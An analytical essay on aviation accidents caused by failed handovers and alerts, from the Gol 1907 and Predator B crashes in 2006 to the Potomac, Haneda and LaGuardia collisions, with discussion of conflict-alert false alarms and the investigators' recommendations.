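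The sector 7 controller then handed his desk to a colleague and told him that the Legacy was cleared to 36,000 feet. The new controller started calling the aircraft at 19:26, but it was already out of range on its assigned frequency. Its pilots did not realise this, because they could still hear other aircraft and controllers talking. The centre had combined three sectors at one desk, and some of the frequencies that could have reached the Legacy were not selected there. The emergency frequency was working, but nobody used it or asked another aircraft to relay a message.

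Shortly before the collision, the Brasília centre handed the Legacy over to the Amazon centre without mentioning that the aircraft had no radio contact and no working transponder. By then the mistake had persisted through two changes of sector and a change of controller.

Even at 36,000 feet, the Legacy would have been too close to the Gol flight under the separation rules. Controllers could use a vertical separation of 1,000 feet only if the aircraft had a working transponder and two-way radio contact; otherwise the minimum was 2,000 feet. The NTSB pointed out that Brasília had the Gol flight's details and could have asked the Amazon centre to move it. This is the most telling point in the American analysis, because no longer knowing the Legacy's height was reason enough to act, even if nobody had spotted the false clearance.

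### The Brazilian report and the American dissent

*Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008), published by the trade publication AIN, summarised the Brazilian findings, which included a botched clearance, an hour without communication and a disabled transponder. CENIPA deliberately did not rank the factors. It traced the altitude problem to the runway at São José dos Campos, where the ground controller had cleared the Legacy to Manaus at 37,000 feet without saying how far that level applied. The pilots took it to apply all the way. CENIPA also counted the crew's hurried flight planning as a contributing factor. It held that a controller only had to compare the two numbers in the label and act if they differed.

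The NTSB accepted the facts in the Brazilian report but disputed its conclusions. Its *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident* gives the probable cause as both aircraft following clearances that sent them in opposite directions along the same airway at the same altitude. The NTSB attributed this to many individual and institutional failings in air traffic control. It treated the transponder and the poor communication as contributing factors, and rejected the criticism of the crew's planning because the pilots had flown exactly as cleared. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, sided with the NTSB and called the Brazilian report a "missed opportunity", as quoted in AIN's *Int'l ATC Group Sides with NTSB on Brazil Midair* (2009).

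Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The Brazilian air force ran both the investigation centre and the air traffic control system, while the American team's advisers included Boeing, the avionics maker Honeywell and ExcelAire itself. The Americans have the stronger case about the display. The NTSB called it a latent error to show requested and cleared altitudes identically. It also noted that typing in a new level helps a controller confirm that he has issued it, a check that the automatic change removed.

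CENIPA still has a point about comparing the numbers, because "370=360" is normal for an aircraft about to descend but not for one that stays level for several minutes. The Americans also conceded that the pilots spent about an hour at a level unusual for their direction of flight without asking whether it was right. The pilots could not have descended on their own initiative, but they could have asked while they still had radio contact.

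CENIPA recommended a more noticeable alert for the loss of transponder height, and software that warns when an aircraft's actual level differs from its cleared one. The software warning would have worked only before 19:02, while the transponder was still reporting. The label would also have to be fixed first. If it still changed automatically, the warning could go off for every aircraft nearing a planned change of level that its controller had not yet cleared, and controllers would soon learn to ignore it. The NTSB addressed the source of the problem by proposing that planned and cleared levels look different, and that the military height estimate appear only when a controller asked for it.

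CENIPA wrote its report for prevention and warned against using it to assign blame, though Brazil prosecuted both pilots and controllers.

### Arizona: one lever with two jobs

Five months before the Brazilian collision, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan, on a night patrol near the Mexican border. Its pilot sat in a ground control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally used one and a camera operator the other, but either console could control the aircraft.

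Each console had a lever called the condition lever. What it did depended on whether that console was flying the aircraft or working the camera:

| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris where it is |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow | Narrows the iris |

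In the early hours of 25 April 2006 the pilot's console froze, and he moved control of the aircraft to the camera operator's console. The checklist told him to match the second console's levers to the first before switching, but he did not use it. One of those levers adjusted the camera's iris when the console was running the camera, but controlled the fuel valve when it was flying the aircraft. The camera operator usually left this lever in the middle, which held the iris steady. When the second console took over the aircraft, the lever closed the fuel valve without anyone having moved it.

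The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground station so that the drone would treat the link as lost and follow its programmed response, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until contact returned. This would have been sensible if the consoles had been the only problem, but the drone could not climb without an engine. It glided down until the terrain blocked the radio signal, and the pilot could not reconnect. It hit the ground at about 03:50, ten nautical miles from Nogales airport. The crash injured nobody, though FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs* puts the nearest house within 300 feet of the crash site.

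The lost-link program was written for an aircraft on which only the radio had failed. By invoking it, the pilot gave control to software that could not fix the fault, and cut off the only people who could have reopened the fuel valve.

The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives as the probable cause that the pilot had not followed the checklist and that no flight instructor was in the control station. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The board also criticised the manufacturer's maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight of its drone programme. Consoles had already frozen nine times in three months, and nobody had found the reason. The pilot was also not proficient in emergency procedures, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Range Of Safety Issues In UAV Investigation*.

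This was the NTSB's first investigation of a drone accident, and it led to 22 recommendations. Among other things, the board wanted a design that prevented accidental engine shutdowns, and visible and audible warnings, ranked by urgency, of faults such as engine failure. I think these recommendations address a more basic problem than the probable cause does. Only a checklist kept an ordinary camera setting from shutting down the engine, and the pilot had to remember it at the moment his screen froze.

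### The same fault in Warwickshire, 2025

A delivery drone crashed in England in much the same way nineteen years later. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes the accident in *PW Orca* (2025). The Orca, an electric aircraft weighing about 39 kilograms, was shuttling between a farm and a field beside a Coventry hospital. One pilot controlled it from an office some miles away. A second, the safety pilot, stood at the hospital with a short-range handset, ready to take over in an emergency. Each had a switch that armed or disarmed the motors, and they coordinated by radio to keep the two switches in the same position.

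On 25 March 2025 the drone took off from the farm while the safety pilot's switch was still on "disarm". The switch had no effect while the handset was out of range, but about 50 seconds into the flight the drone picked up the handset's signal and cut its motors almost immediately. It stalled and fell into a wood that was open to the public. Disarming the drone had also disabled its emergency parachute, which the operator had not realised would happen.

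Unlike the Predator's designers, the Orca's manufacturer had foreseen the mismatch. The drone was supposed to ignore a "disarm" signal until it had detected the switch moving to "arm" and back. But in November 2024 the manufacturer had added a filter to remove glitches in the handset's signal, and the filter accidentally stopped this protection from working. The manufacturer had released the update without retesting that case.

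The manufacturer thought the safety pilot unnecessary, and no other operator of this type of drone used one. Its view has some support, since the second handset brought down a drone that was otherwise flying normally. A backup controller helps only if someone is sure to notice when the two sets of controls are set differently. The operator's checklist had no step in which one pilot asked for the switch position and the other checked and answered. The operator has since added one and asked the manufacturer to make disarming in flight impossible.

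### Wales: stopping an aircraft that was saving itself

On 13 June 2018 WK050, a Watchkeeper surveillance drone built by Thales for the British Army, was landing automatically at Aberporth in west Wales. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted copy of its inquiry report after a freedom of information request, and BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* describes the crash. The drone touched down beyond the planned point and veered right. Its computer did not register the landing, so the drone aborted it as it approached the end of the runway, powered up the engine and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres past the landing point, less than a mile from a school that was holding its sports day.

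The inquiry concluded that cutting the engine caused the accident. If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its go-around (the climb and circuit after an abandoned landing), and they could have commanded another landing attempt.

That is probably right about the last few seconds, but the computer had already failed to detect that the drone had landed. The crew, watching the drone swerve along the runway without stopping, had reason to think it was out of control. Cutting the engine is reasonable when a drone is running off a runway but wrong when it has just taken off again, and the situation changed within moments. The crew needed to know immediately that the drone had aborted the landing.

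The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes two earlier Watchkeeper crashes in which crews had overridden the automatic landing system. In 2014 a crew engaged an override to make sure that their drone landed before a storm arrived. In 2015, at Boscombe Down, a crew used the override while part of the automatic landing equipment was out of use. The override changed the logic of the landing, and the drone pitched nose-down into the runway at 35 degrees, in circumstances very similar to those of the first crash.

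Crews may still need to interrupt the automation, but they cannot judge well when to do so if they don't know what the aircraft will do next. After two more Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, Richard Felton, a former head of Britain's Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked. Janes also reports that he complained about the "disproportionate level of complexity" facing its crews.

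Another British drone, a Malloy T150, crashed in June 2023 after its pilot took control back from the automation. He was flying it manually when it crossed a geofence, a programmed boundary, and switched to an automatic mode. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual. The AAIB found that the low throttle setting then took effect and he could not recover. As with the Predator's condition lever, the position the control was already in took effect at the handover. The drone's operator no longer uses the manual mode and encourages crew members to use standard phrases with each other.

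### What a handover has to transfer

The person taking over needs to know the state of the vehicle, including its height, speed and engine power, and which of those figures are unreliable. They also need to know which mode is active, what they still have to do, and who now has control.

Skilled crews can lose track of which automatic systems are on, even when they sit side by side. At Stansted in March 2024, the co-pilot of a Boeing 737 flew a go-around by hand, then passed control to the captain in order to program the next approach. The captain did not realise that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off. The aircraft descended about 550 feet before either pilot noticed, according to the AAIB.

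Crews can also easily lose track of unfinished actions during a handover. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* describes a captain who accidentally moved his sidestick while the first officer was flying a go-around. An alert warned them that both were steering. The captain pressed the button that gives one stick priority and announced "I have control", which settled who was flying. But the handover interrupted the go-around procedure, and the crew completed some of its steps out of order.

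Designers can prevent the Arizona failure by blocking the transfer of control until both sets of levers match, or by making the new console keep the engine's current setting until the pilot deliberately changes it. Either is safer than a checklist alone. Using separate levers for the camera's iris and the engine would be better still. As the Orca shows, such protections remain reliable only if somebody retests them after each software change.

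Mode changes need to be hard to miss, especially those a machine makes by itself. In Brasília, a small "Z" in place of an equals sign was too easy to miss. When an aircraft abandons a landing, the operator should get a distinct sound, a plain message such as "going around", and a statement of what the aircraft will do next if nobody intervenes.

Read-back, which pilots already use for controllers' instructions, catches mishearing and omissions. It would not have saved Gol 1907, because the relieving controller could have repeated "cleared to 36,000 feet" and his colleague would have confirmed the error. The information has to be checked at its source, which here meant asking the Legacy's pilots, while the radio still worked, what level they were cleared to.

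Overlap, where the outgoing person stays until the new one understands the situation, has a similar weakness if both believe the same wrong thing, but it gives the newcomer time to ask questions before becoming responsible. CENIPA wanted Brazilian centres to consider recording audio and video of both controllers at each shift change, so that supervisors could check that these briefings were done properly.

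Accident investigators seldom measure how much time a newcomer needs, but they often record how much time people had. The relieving controller in Brasília had more than half an hour and never discovered the error, because nothing prompted him to question what he had been told. The Orca's crew had almost no time, since a fall from the aircraft's cruising height of 60 metres takes about four seconds at the 3,000 feet per minute it reached. The switch that cut the motors had also disabled the parachute. By then, no amount of overlap or training would have helped the crew, so the protection had to be in the aircraft.

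## Washington, 2025: a conflict alert among many

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and the helicopter's three crew members died. The controller's conflict alert worked, unlike the one at Überlingen, which had been out of service. It started 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller radioed the helicopter about six seconds later.

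The airliner was American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita. The helicopter's pilot was on a check flight with night vision goggles, and an instructor beside her handled the radio. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), is the fullest account.

### One controller for airliners and helicopters

The tower had one position for aircraft using the runways and another for helicopters passing through. Under its procedures, the helicopter position should normally have had its own controller until 21:30 on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine the two. The tower had been running both from one desk since 15:40. Investigators could not find out why, because nobody had been required to log a reason since June 2024. Three qualified controllers were on a break, so the tower had enough staff to separate the positions.

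Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. His radio transmissions had risen from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, and said he would have asked to split the positions if two more helicopters had arrived. The supervisor, who had been in that role for more than two hours, thought the tower was handling only one helicopter at a time. The agreement that limits controllers to two hours without a break does not cover supervisors.

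Airliners and helicopters also used separate radio frequencies. Every crew could hear the controller, but the helicopter and airliner crews could not hear each other.

### Leaving the pilots to keep apart

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path down the river with a ceiling of 200 feet at that point. The route passed under the approach to runway 33, which only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals used. Most landed on the longer runway 1. That night, arrivals were coming in closer together than the tower had asked for, leaving too little room for departures, so the controller asked flight 5342 to circle to runway 33 instead. The captain told his first officer that he didn't really want to, then accepted.

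Radar rules would have required 1.5 nautical miles or 500 feet between the two aircraft. Controllers could set those minimums aside by using *visual separation*, in which a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. Visual separation has no minimum distance. A former manager said the tower relied on pilots in this way "99% of the time", because the helicopter routes ran so close to the runways.

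Helicopter crews had reasons to agree quickly. An Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before he saw it, because he might otherwise have to wait. He did so only when he knew the traffic was far away and expected to see it soon. The habit usually does no harm, but it leaves the controller believing that a pilot is watching an aircraft the pilot has not yet seen.

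| Time | Seconds left | Tower | Helicopter | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:46:02 | 117 | Tells the helicopter about an airliner circling to runway 33 | Interference removes the word "circling". The instructor reports the traffic in sight and gets visual separation | Is circling towards runway 33, 6.5 nautical miles from the helicopter |
| 20:47:33 | 26 | Conflict alert starts while the controller is busy with a medical helicopter | Is flying down the river | Is turning onto its final approach |
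| 20:47:39 | 20 | Asks the helicopter whether it has the airliner in sight | | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 20:47:42 | 17 | Tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner | A pilot presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks the words "pass behind" | |
| 20:47:44 | 15 | Approves visual separation again | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight | |
| 20:47:52 | 7 | Conflict alert stops. Two seconds later another airliner calls | The instructor asks the pilot to come left | Levels its wings for landing |
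| 20:47:59 | 0 | Conflict alert starts again | Collides at about 278 feet | Collides, about a second after the crew see the helicopter |

At the first call, flight 5342 was one of five airliners approaching from the south, and each looked like a point of light to the helicopter's crew. The instructor answered almost immediately. The NTSB concluded that he had not identified the airliner and had probably picked the wrong light. His last instruction supports this. He told the pilot to come left and added, "I think that's why he's asking". Moving left would have taken them away from aircraft landing on runway 1, but flight 5342 was already on their left.

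Looking harder might not have prevented the collision. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the windscreen, so it attracts little attention. This one was also among city lights, and it was outside the goggles' field of view when the instructor looked straight ahead. The investigators cite a model, based on test flights, in which the chance of spotting another aircraft by day reaches 85% only 12 seconds before a collision if the closing speed is 120 knots. The two aircraft in Washington were closing at about 200 knots at night.

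### What the controller did with six seconds

Six seconds is a fast reaction. In a study cited by the NTSB, expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the type of event. The Washington controller recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so he may not have been reacting to the alert.

The controller's next words matter more than the delay. American rules call for a safety alert, in which the controller gives the other aircraft's position and, if possible, a way to avoid it, ending with the word "immediately". He could have told the helicopter crew that the airliner was at ten o'clock, less than a mile away, and instructed them to turn. Instead he asked whether they could see it. That question took less thought under pressure but gave the instructor no help in finding the airliner, so the second "yes" was no more reliable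 than the first.

The controller's next transmission contained a useful instruction, but the helicopter's own radio blocked it. Neither side knew, because the equipment does not indicate when two people transmit at once. The controller gave the airliner's crew no warning. If they were listening, they heard him ask about their aircraft and approve visual separation, which would have reassured them. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert could have let either crew avoid the collision.

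Two other people in the tower could have stepped in. An assistant, whose main duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor was listening to the controller's transmissions on a loudspeaker and later did not remember the alert.

### Three calculations, one signal

The conflict alert in the Washington tower uses three algorithms, any of which can trigger it alone. The *linear* algorithm checks for aircraft whose present courses will bring them too close together. The *manoeuvre* algorithm checks for conflicts involving a turn or other change of path, and the *proximity* algorithm checks for aircraft that are already close.

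The system combines the results of its three algorithms into a single yes or no and discards the reason for the alert. The controller therefore always gets the same tone, the same flashing "CA" beside both aircraft and the same entry in a list, and has to look at the two aircraft to work out how urgent the problem is. An FAA manager testified that available software improvements could give each algorithm its own colour or sound.

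The conflict alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the 30 minutes before the accident. Some of those transmissions picked up the same continuing alert, and radar replays of the last 18 minutes showed five separate activations, about one every three and a half minutes. Controllers said that the alert often sounded for aircraft already flying apart, or continued after they had dealt with the problem. Visual separation probably adds to the number of alerts, since it allows aircraft to pass closer than the radar minimum.

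### How many alerts tell controllers anything?

The FAA had studied the problem 18 years earlier, after a collision and a near miss with an antenna in which controllers seemed to have missed alerts or responded badly. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched computer records with radio recordings for 607 conflict alerts from five centres handling cruising traffic and 17 facilities handling traffic around airports. They looked for any instruction, traffic warning or call to another controller that dealt with each conflict.

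| | Cruising traffic | Around airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 231 | 376 |
| Share with no response | 62% | 44% |
| Share too brief for a response to take effect | 31% | 36% |

The last row comes from a slightly different set of alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that a controller, pilot and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to react, because a radio exchange about a manoeuvre takes roughly 11 seconds and a landing airliner needs another 10 to 12 to start climbing. Many alerts lasted less than 20 seconds. The Washington controller first spoke 20 seconds before the collision, so even a perfect instruction would have had little time to work.

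When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. From these results the researchers estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts. We get the same range if we count an alert as useful only when the response came after it. Around airports, controllers responded to the conflict in 56% of alerts, and 33% of those responses came after the alert. That makes about 18% of all alerts useful and roughly 81% nuisances. The same calculation gives about 87% for cruising traffic.

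That is a reasonable estimate of how often controllers learn something new from the alert, but a poor guide to whether they can ignore it. In the study, approving visual separation counts as a response. The Washington controller had done that more than 80 seconds before his alert, so by this measure he had already dealt with the conflict. But a controller who acts early can still be relying on a mistake, and the alert is then the last chance to discover it.

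None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the study's wider sample led to a recorded failure to keep aircraft apart. This reflects well on the controllers, but it also means the study could not show whether nuisance alerts make them miss a dangerous one, as the researchers thought they might.

### Do controllers stop believing the alert?

Psychologists use the term *cry-wolf effect* when people who have heard many false alarms respond late to a genuine one or not at all. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, has warned of the effect in a working paper, but Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it in 495 real alerts and did not find it.

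Wickens, Rice and colleagues worked from radar tracks, a method they describe in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. The tracks showed whether each alert was true or false, whether an aircraft changed course or height in response, and whether the two aircraft lost separation. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share varied widely among the five centres. If controllers had learned from false alerts to ignore the system, the centres with the most false alerts should have had more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses were slower. Controllers often acted before the alert, as in the FAA study.

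The 45% and the FAA's 81 to 87% are compatible because they measure different things. An alert about a real conflict is still a nuisance if the controller has already spotted the conflict.

Of the two studies, the one by Wickens and colleagues better tests the cry-wolf effect because it looked specifically at how controllers handled true alerts. But it covered cruising traffic, where controllers watch a radar screen throughout and usually have minutes to plan. A tower controller has less time and spends much of it looking out of the window. The false-alert rate can also be far higher. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African centre to be false. People might well respond differently to a system that is wrong nearly every time than to one that is wrong about half the time.

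The cry-wolf effect does not explain the controller's behaviour well, since he acted within seconds. It may better explain the supervisor's, although the NTSB blamed his long time on duty and complacency. Nobody can separate the effects of those from the effect of hearing the alert all evening.

### Why a good alert is usually wrong

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts when the danger is rare. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system flags 95% of the dangerous situations and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 situations, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

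share of alerts that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

So about ten out of eleven alerts are false, even though the system classifies 99% of harmless situations correctly. The numbers are invented, but any alert for a rare event has this problem.

Designers can raise the threshold so that the system needs stronger evidence before it sounds an alert. The table shows the effect of reducing false alerts tenfold. It uses the standard model from signal detection theory, in which the strength of the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for dangerous situations and one for harmless ones.

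| Per 100,000 situations | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations caught | 95 | 81 |
| Dangerous situations missed | 5 | 19 |
| False alerts | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 45% |

Controllers get about 900 fewer interruptions, and nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, but the system misses almost four times as many dangerous situations. Alerts often come later as well, because the evidence gets stronger as the aircraft get closer. In Washington, waiting for more certainty would have used up some of the 26 seconds.

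A *graded alert* avoids part of this trade-off by using both thresholds. In this example, 1,094 situations would produce a signal, urgent for the 181 with the strongest evidence and quiet for the rest. The system would still miss only five dangerous situations completely, but 14 others would get just the quiet signal, which a busy controller might overlook.

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended graded alerts in 2007, along with a snooze function that would silence an alert until the situation met further criteria. After Washington, the NTSB asked the FAA to make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and to train controllers on the new version. The request is sensible and overdue. A graded alert might have made the assistant and the supervisor look up, or prompted the controller to give an order. But the controller already knew that the aircraft were too close, and an alert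 in the tower could not have shown the helicopter's crew where to look. The evidence for graded alerts is also weaker than the arguments for them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, called for more research on their benefits.

### The causes, and the response so far

The NTSB did not include the tower's conflict alert in its probable cause or contributing factors. It first cited the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach, not reviewing the route regularly and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It also criticised the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving. Further causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep visually clear of the airliner, the workload at the combined position, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood altimeter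 errors. The helicopter was above its 200-foot limit, probably because its altimeters read about 100 feet too low.

This ordering is right, because a better alert would still have left helicopters flying under landing airliners at night, with pilots responsible for spotting them. About half of the 523 helicopter flights that investigators examined on that part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at some point. In 2023 the centre that guides aircraft towards the airport asked for fewer arrivals per hour, and local managers were told that the request was "too political". The NTSB's announcement of its findings, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), also stresses airspace design and oversight.

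The FAA started with the route, restricting the airspace immediately after the accident. In March 2025 it removed that stretch of Route 4 from the charts and banned the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. It also cut arrivals on runway 1 from 36 an hour to 30. These changes reduce the danger at this airport more reliably than any alert could, because they keep helicopters and planes apart.

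The NTSB wants pilots at other airports to have better information of their own. Most aircraft in busy airspace already broadcast their satellite position using ADS-B Out. The board asked the FAA to also require ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts, along with a cockpit display and audible alerts. The Black Hawk's crew had tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, 22 seconds earlier than the controller's alert. But Army pilots seldom looked at the tablets on these low routes, and their helmets could not play the app's audible alerts.

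The board also asked for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, on new and existing airliners, and for a version for helicopters. In simulations of the accident, letting ACAS X issue avoidance instructions below the height at which TCAS stops issuing them cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. The board was right to ask the FAA to establish first that lowering this height limit is safe, because the limit prevents nuisance alerts near runways.

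Congress took longer, and in July the House and Senate still had competing bills (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). In November they agreed on ADS-B In but were still negotiating the military provisions (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). On 7 December the Senate Commerce Committee announced a final agreement among four committees (*Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The deal includes an ADS-B In requirement from 2031, changes to military aviation and reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). It would cover military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace (Scripps News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026), but as of 8 December Congress had not voted on it.

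## Runway collisions at Haneda in 2024 and LaGuardia in 2026: an unseen warning and a missing one

In Washington the controller received an alert and spoke within seconds. At Tokyo's Haneda airport on 2 January 2024, tower screens showed the runway in yellow for 68 seconds before a landing airliner hit an aircraft stopped on it, but the controllers did not notice the warning. At New York's LaGuardia airport on 22 March 2026, the warning system gave no alert before a landing jet hit a fire truck.

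### How a tower keeps a runway clear

A ground controller directs traffic on the taxiways, and a tower controller (a "local controller" in the United States) decides who may use the runway. Aircraft and vehicles on the ground wait behind a painted line, the holding point, until the tower controller lets them onto the runway. He checks the runway mainly by looking out of the window. He must also remember what he has already allowed, because he may clear an aircraft to land when it is five miles away and handle several other calls before it arrives. If the runway is not free in time, he tells the pilots to go around.

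Busy airports add surface surveillance for darkness and bad weather. Radar on the airfield detects aircraft and vehicles but can't identify them, and two vehicles close together can look like one. Transponders send signals that identify the aircraft or vehicle carrying them. Several receivers around the airport pick up the same signal at slightly different moments, and a computer calculates the position from the differences, a method called multilateration. Many aircraft and some vehicles also broadcast their positions by ADS-B. Software combines these sources into tracks, each with a position, speed and direction. LaGuardia uses an American system called ASDE-X.

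The software predicts collisions by applying rules to the tracks. Haneda's system used the time until a landing aircraft would reach the start of the runway, much as TCAS uses the time to closest approach. It nominally gave a warning if this time was 48 seconds or less and something else was already past the holding point. An aircraft landing at 140 knots would be about 1.9 nautical miles away at 48 seconds and would have time to go around. The designers added margins for position errors, so the system sometimes gave a warning when nothing was in the way.

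### Haneda: a yellow runway that nobody was watching

A Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 with six people on board was taxiing out that evening. Its copilot correctly read back an instruction to go to the holding point, then ran the checklist for an aircraft that has permission to enter the runway. Both pilots believed they had that permission. They taxied onto the runway and stopped, and a Japan Airlines A350 hit their aircraft while landing. Five of the Dash 8's crew died. All 379 people on the A350 escaped before fire destroyed it. The A350's pilots had not seen the Dash 8, whose rear lights were white, like the runway lights around it.

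The Japan Transport Safety Board, or JTSB (2024), found that the warning system was working normally. From 17:46:20 to 17:47:28, it showed the runway in yellow on screen and changed the colour of both aircraft's labels. The tower had 14 of these displays. According to FlightGlobal, the warning began seven seconds after the Dash 8 crossed the holding point, when the A350 was more than a minute away.

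The tower controller was handling three departures and two arrivals, and had just refused the radar controllers' request to space arrivals more closely. He did not notice whether a warning was showing. He had always found the system hard to rely on because it made no sound and sometimes gave warnings when the runway was clear. Two colleagues thought much the same, and neither remembered seeing a warning. One of them did not normally expect to act on a warning even if he saw it.

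No procedure required them to. The tower had no rules on how to respond to the warning, no training course on it and no material explaining how it worked. The tower did have a monitoring position, but the JTSB's second interim report (2025) says that it normally covered runway A, and the collision happened on runway C. The report compares the system with the conflict alert in the 2001 near collision over Yaizu, where controllers also had no rules for responding to the alert and nobody had taught them that it might not always work as specified. Japan's aviation authority had therefore had an official description of this problem for more than twenty years.

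The controllers' distrust is only part of the explanation, because a controller who has not seen a warning cannot have dismissed it. A controller looking out of the window would at least have heard an audible alarm. New Chitose, an airport whose tower the Ministry of Defense runs, had used a similar system with three different alarm sounds since 2013. But the alert in Washington was also audible, and it did not prevent the collision.

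A departure controller in the radar facility noticed on his airport surface display that the Dash 8 was on the runway, and wondered whether the A350 was going around. He asked the tower what was happening to the A350. The tower controller heard the question, but it did not convey the danger, and the aircraft collided 15 seconds later, according to Jiji Press (2024). Telling the tower that the runway was occupied would have been more useful, though 15 seconds may not have been enough time to prevent the collision.

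The airport's stop bars, rows of red lights across the taxiways, were out of service for construction work. This probably made no difference, because Haneda generally used them only when visibility fell to 600 metres or less, and visibility was far better than that at the time.

### What Japan changed

Nordot reported that within days the transport minister promised to assign staff to watch the runway display constantly, starting that Saturday. This closed the most obvious gap, but it created the kind of job that Bainbridge thought people could not do well for more than half an hour. In June 2024 a government panel proposed adding a sound to the warning, according to ABC News' *Japanese government panel proposes air traffic control measures to boost safety*.

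Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions in Response to the Accident* (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, lists progress since then. Japan has strengthened the controllers' alerts at its eight major airports, although the paper does not describe the new alerts. In April 2025 it created a coordinator's post to improve awareness of arriving and departing traffic, and assigned 56 controllers to it at seven airports. Since 31 March 2026 it has required vehicles that go near the runways at major airports to carry position transmitters. The JTSB had still not finished its investigation.

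### LaGuardia: seven vehicles, two spots on the screen

The New York collision happened nine days before Japan's transmitter rule took effect. A fire truck with the call sign Truck 1 was leading a convoy of seven vehicles to a United Airlines aircraft with a strange smell in the cabin. The truck was crossing runway 4 when it was hit by a CRJ-900 jet that Jazz Aviation was flying from Montreal for Air Canada. Both of the jet's pilots died, and ambulances took 39 people to hospital. The times below come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), which does not yet give a cause.

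| Time | Seconds left | Jet | Truck 1 | Tower and lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 | Is five miles from the runway | Is at the fire station | Controller clears the jet to land |
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Is 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing | Is waiting on the taxiway | Red runway entrance lights come on |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | Is at about 130 feet | Has just asked to cross | Controller clears the convoy to cross |
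| 23:37:07 | 17 | Is at 87 feet | Reads back the clearance and moves off | |
| 23:37:12 | 12 | Is at 30 feet | Is speeding up | Controller instructs another aircraft, then calls "stop" |
| 23:37:17 | 7 | Main wheels touch down | Crosses the holding point at 24 mph | |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | Starts braking | Is about 100 feet from the runway at 29 mph | Controller calls "stop" again |
| 23:37:21 | 3 | | | Red lights go out |
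| 23:37:24 | 0 | Hits the truck at about 90 knots | Has begun to turn left | |

Two controllers were on duty, as the schedule required. The ground controller, who was also in charge of the tower, was busy with the United emergency, so the local controller was giving instructions on both the ground and the runway frequencies. Delays had pushed arrivals and departures after 10 p.m. to more than double the scheduled number (Funk, *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision*, 2026). In August the FAA determined that two controllers had left work an hour early that night (ABC7 Los Angeles, *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane*, 2026). The agency was looking to fire them, according to sources cited by ABC News (*FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision*, 2026).

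The convoy's first call to the tower, 97 seconds before the collision, overlapped with another transmission and was unintelligible, much like the blocked radio calls in Washington. If the controller had heard it, he could have dealt with the crossing while the jet was still 3.7 nautical miles away.

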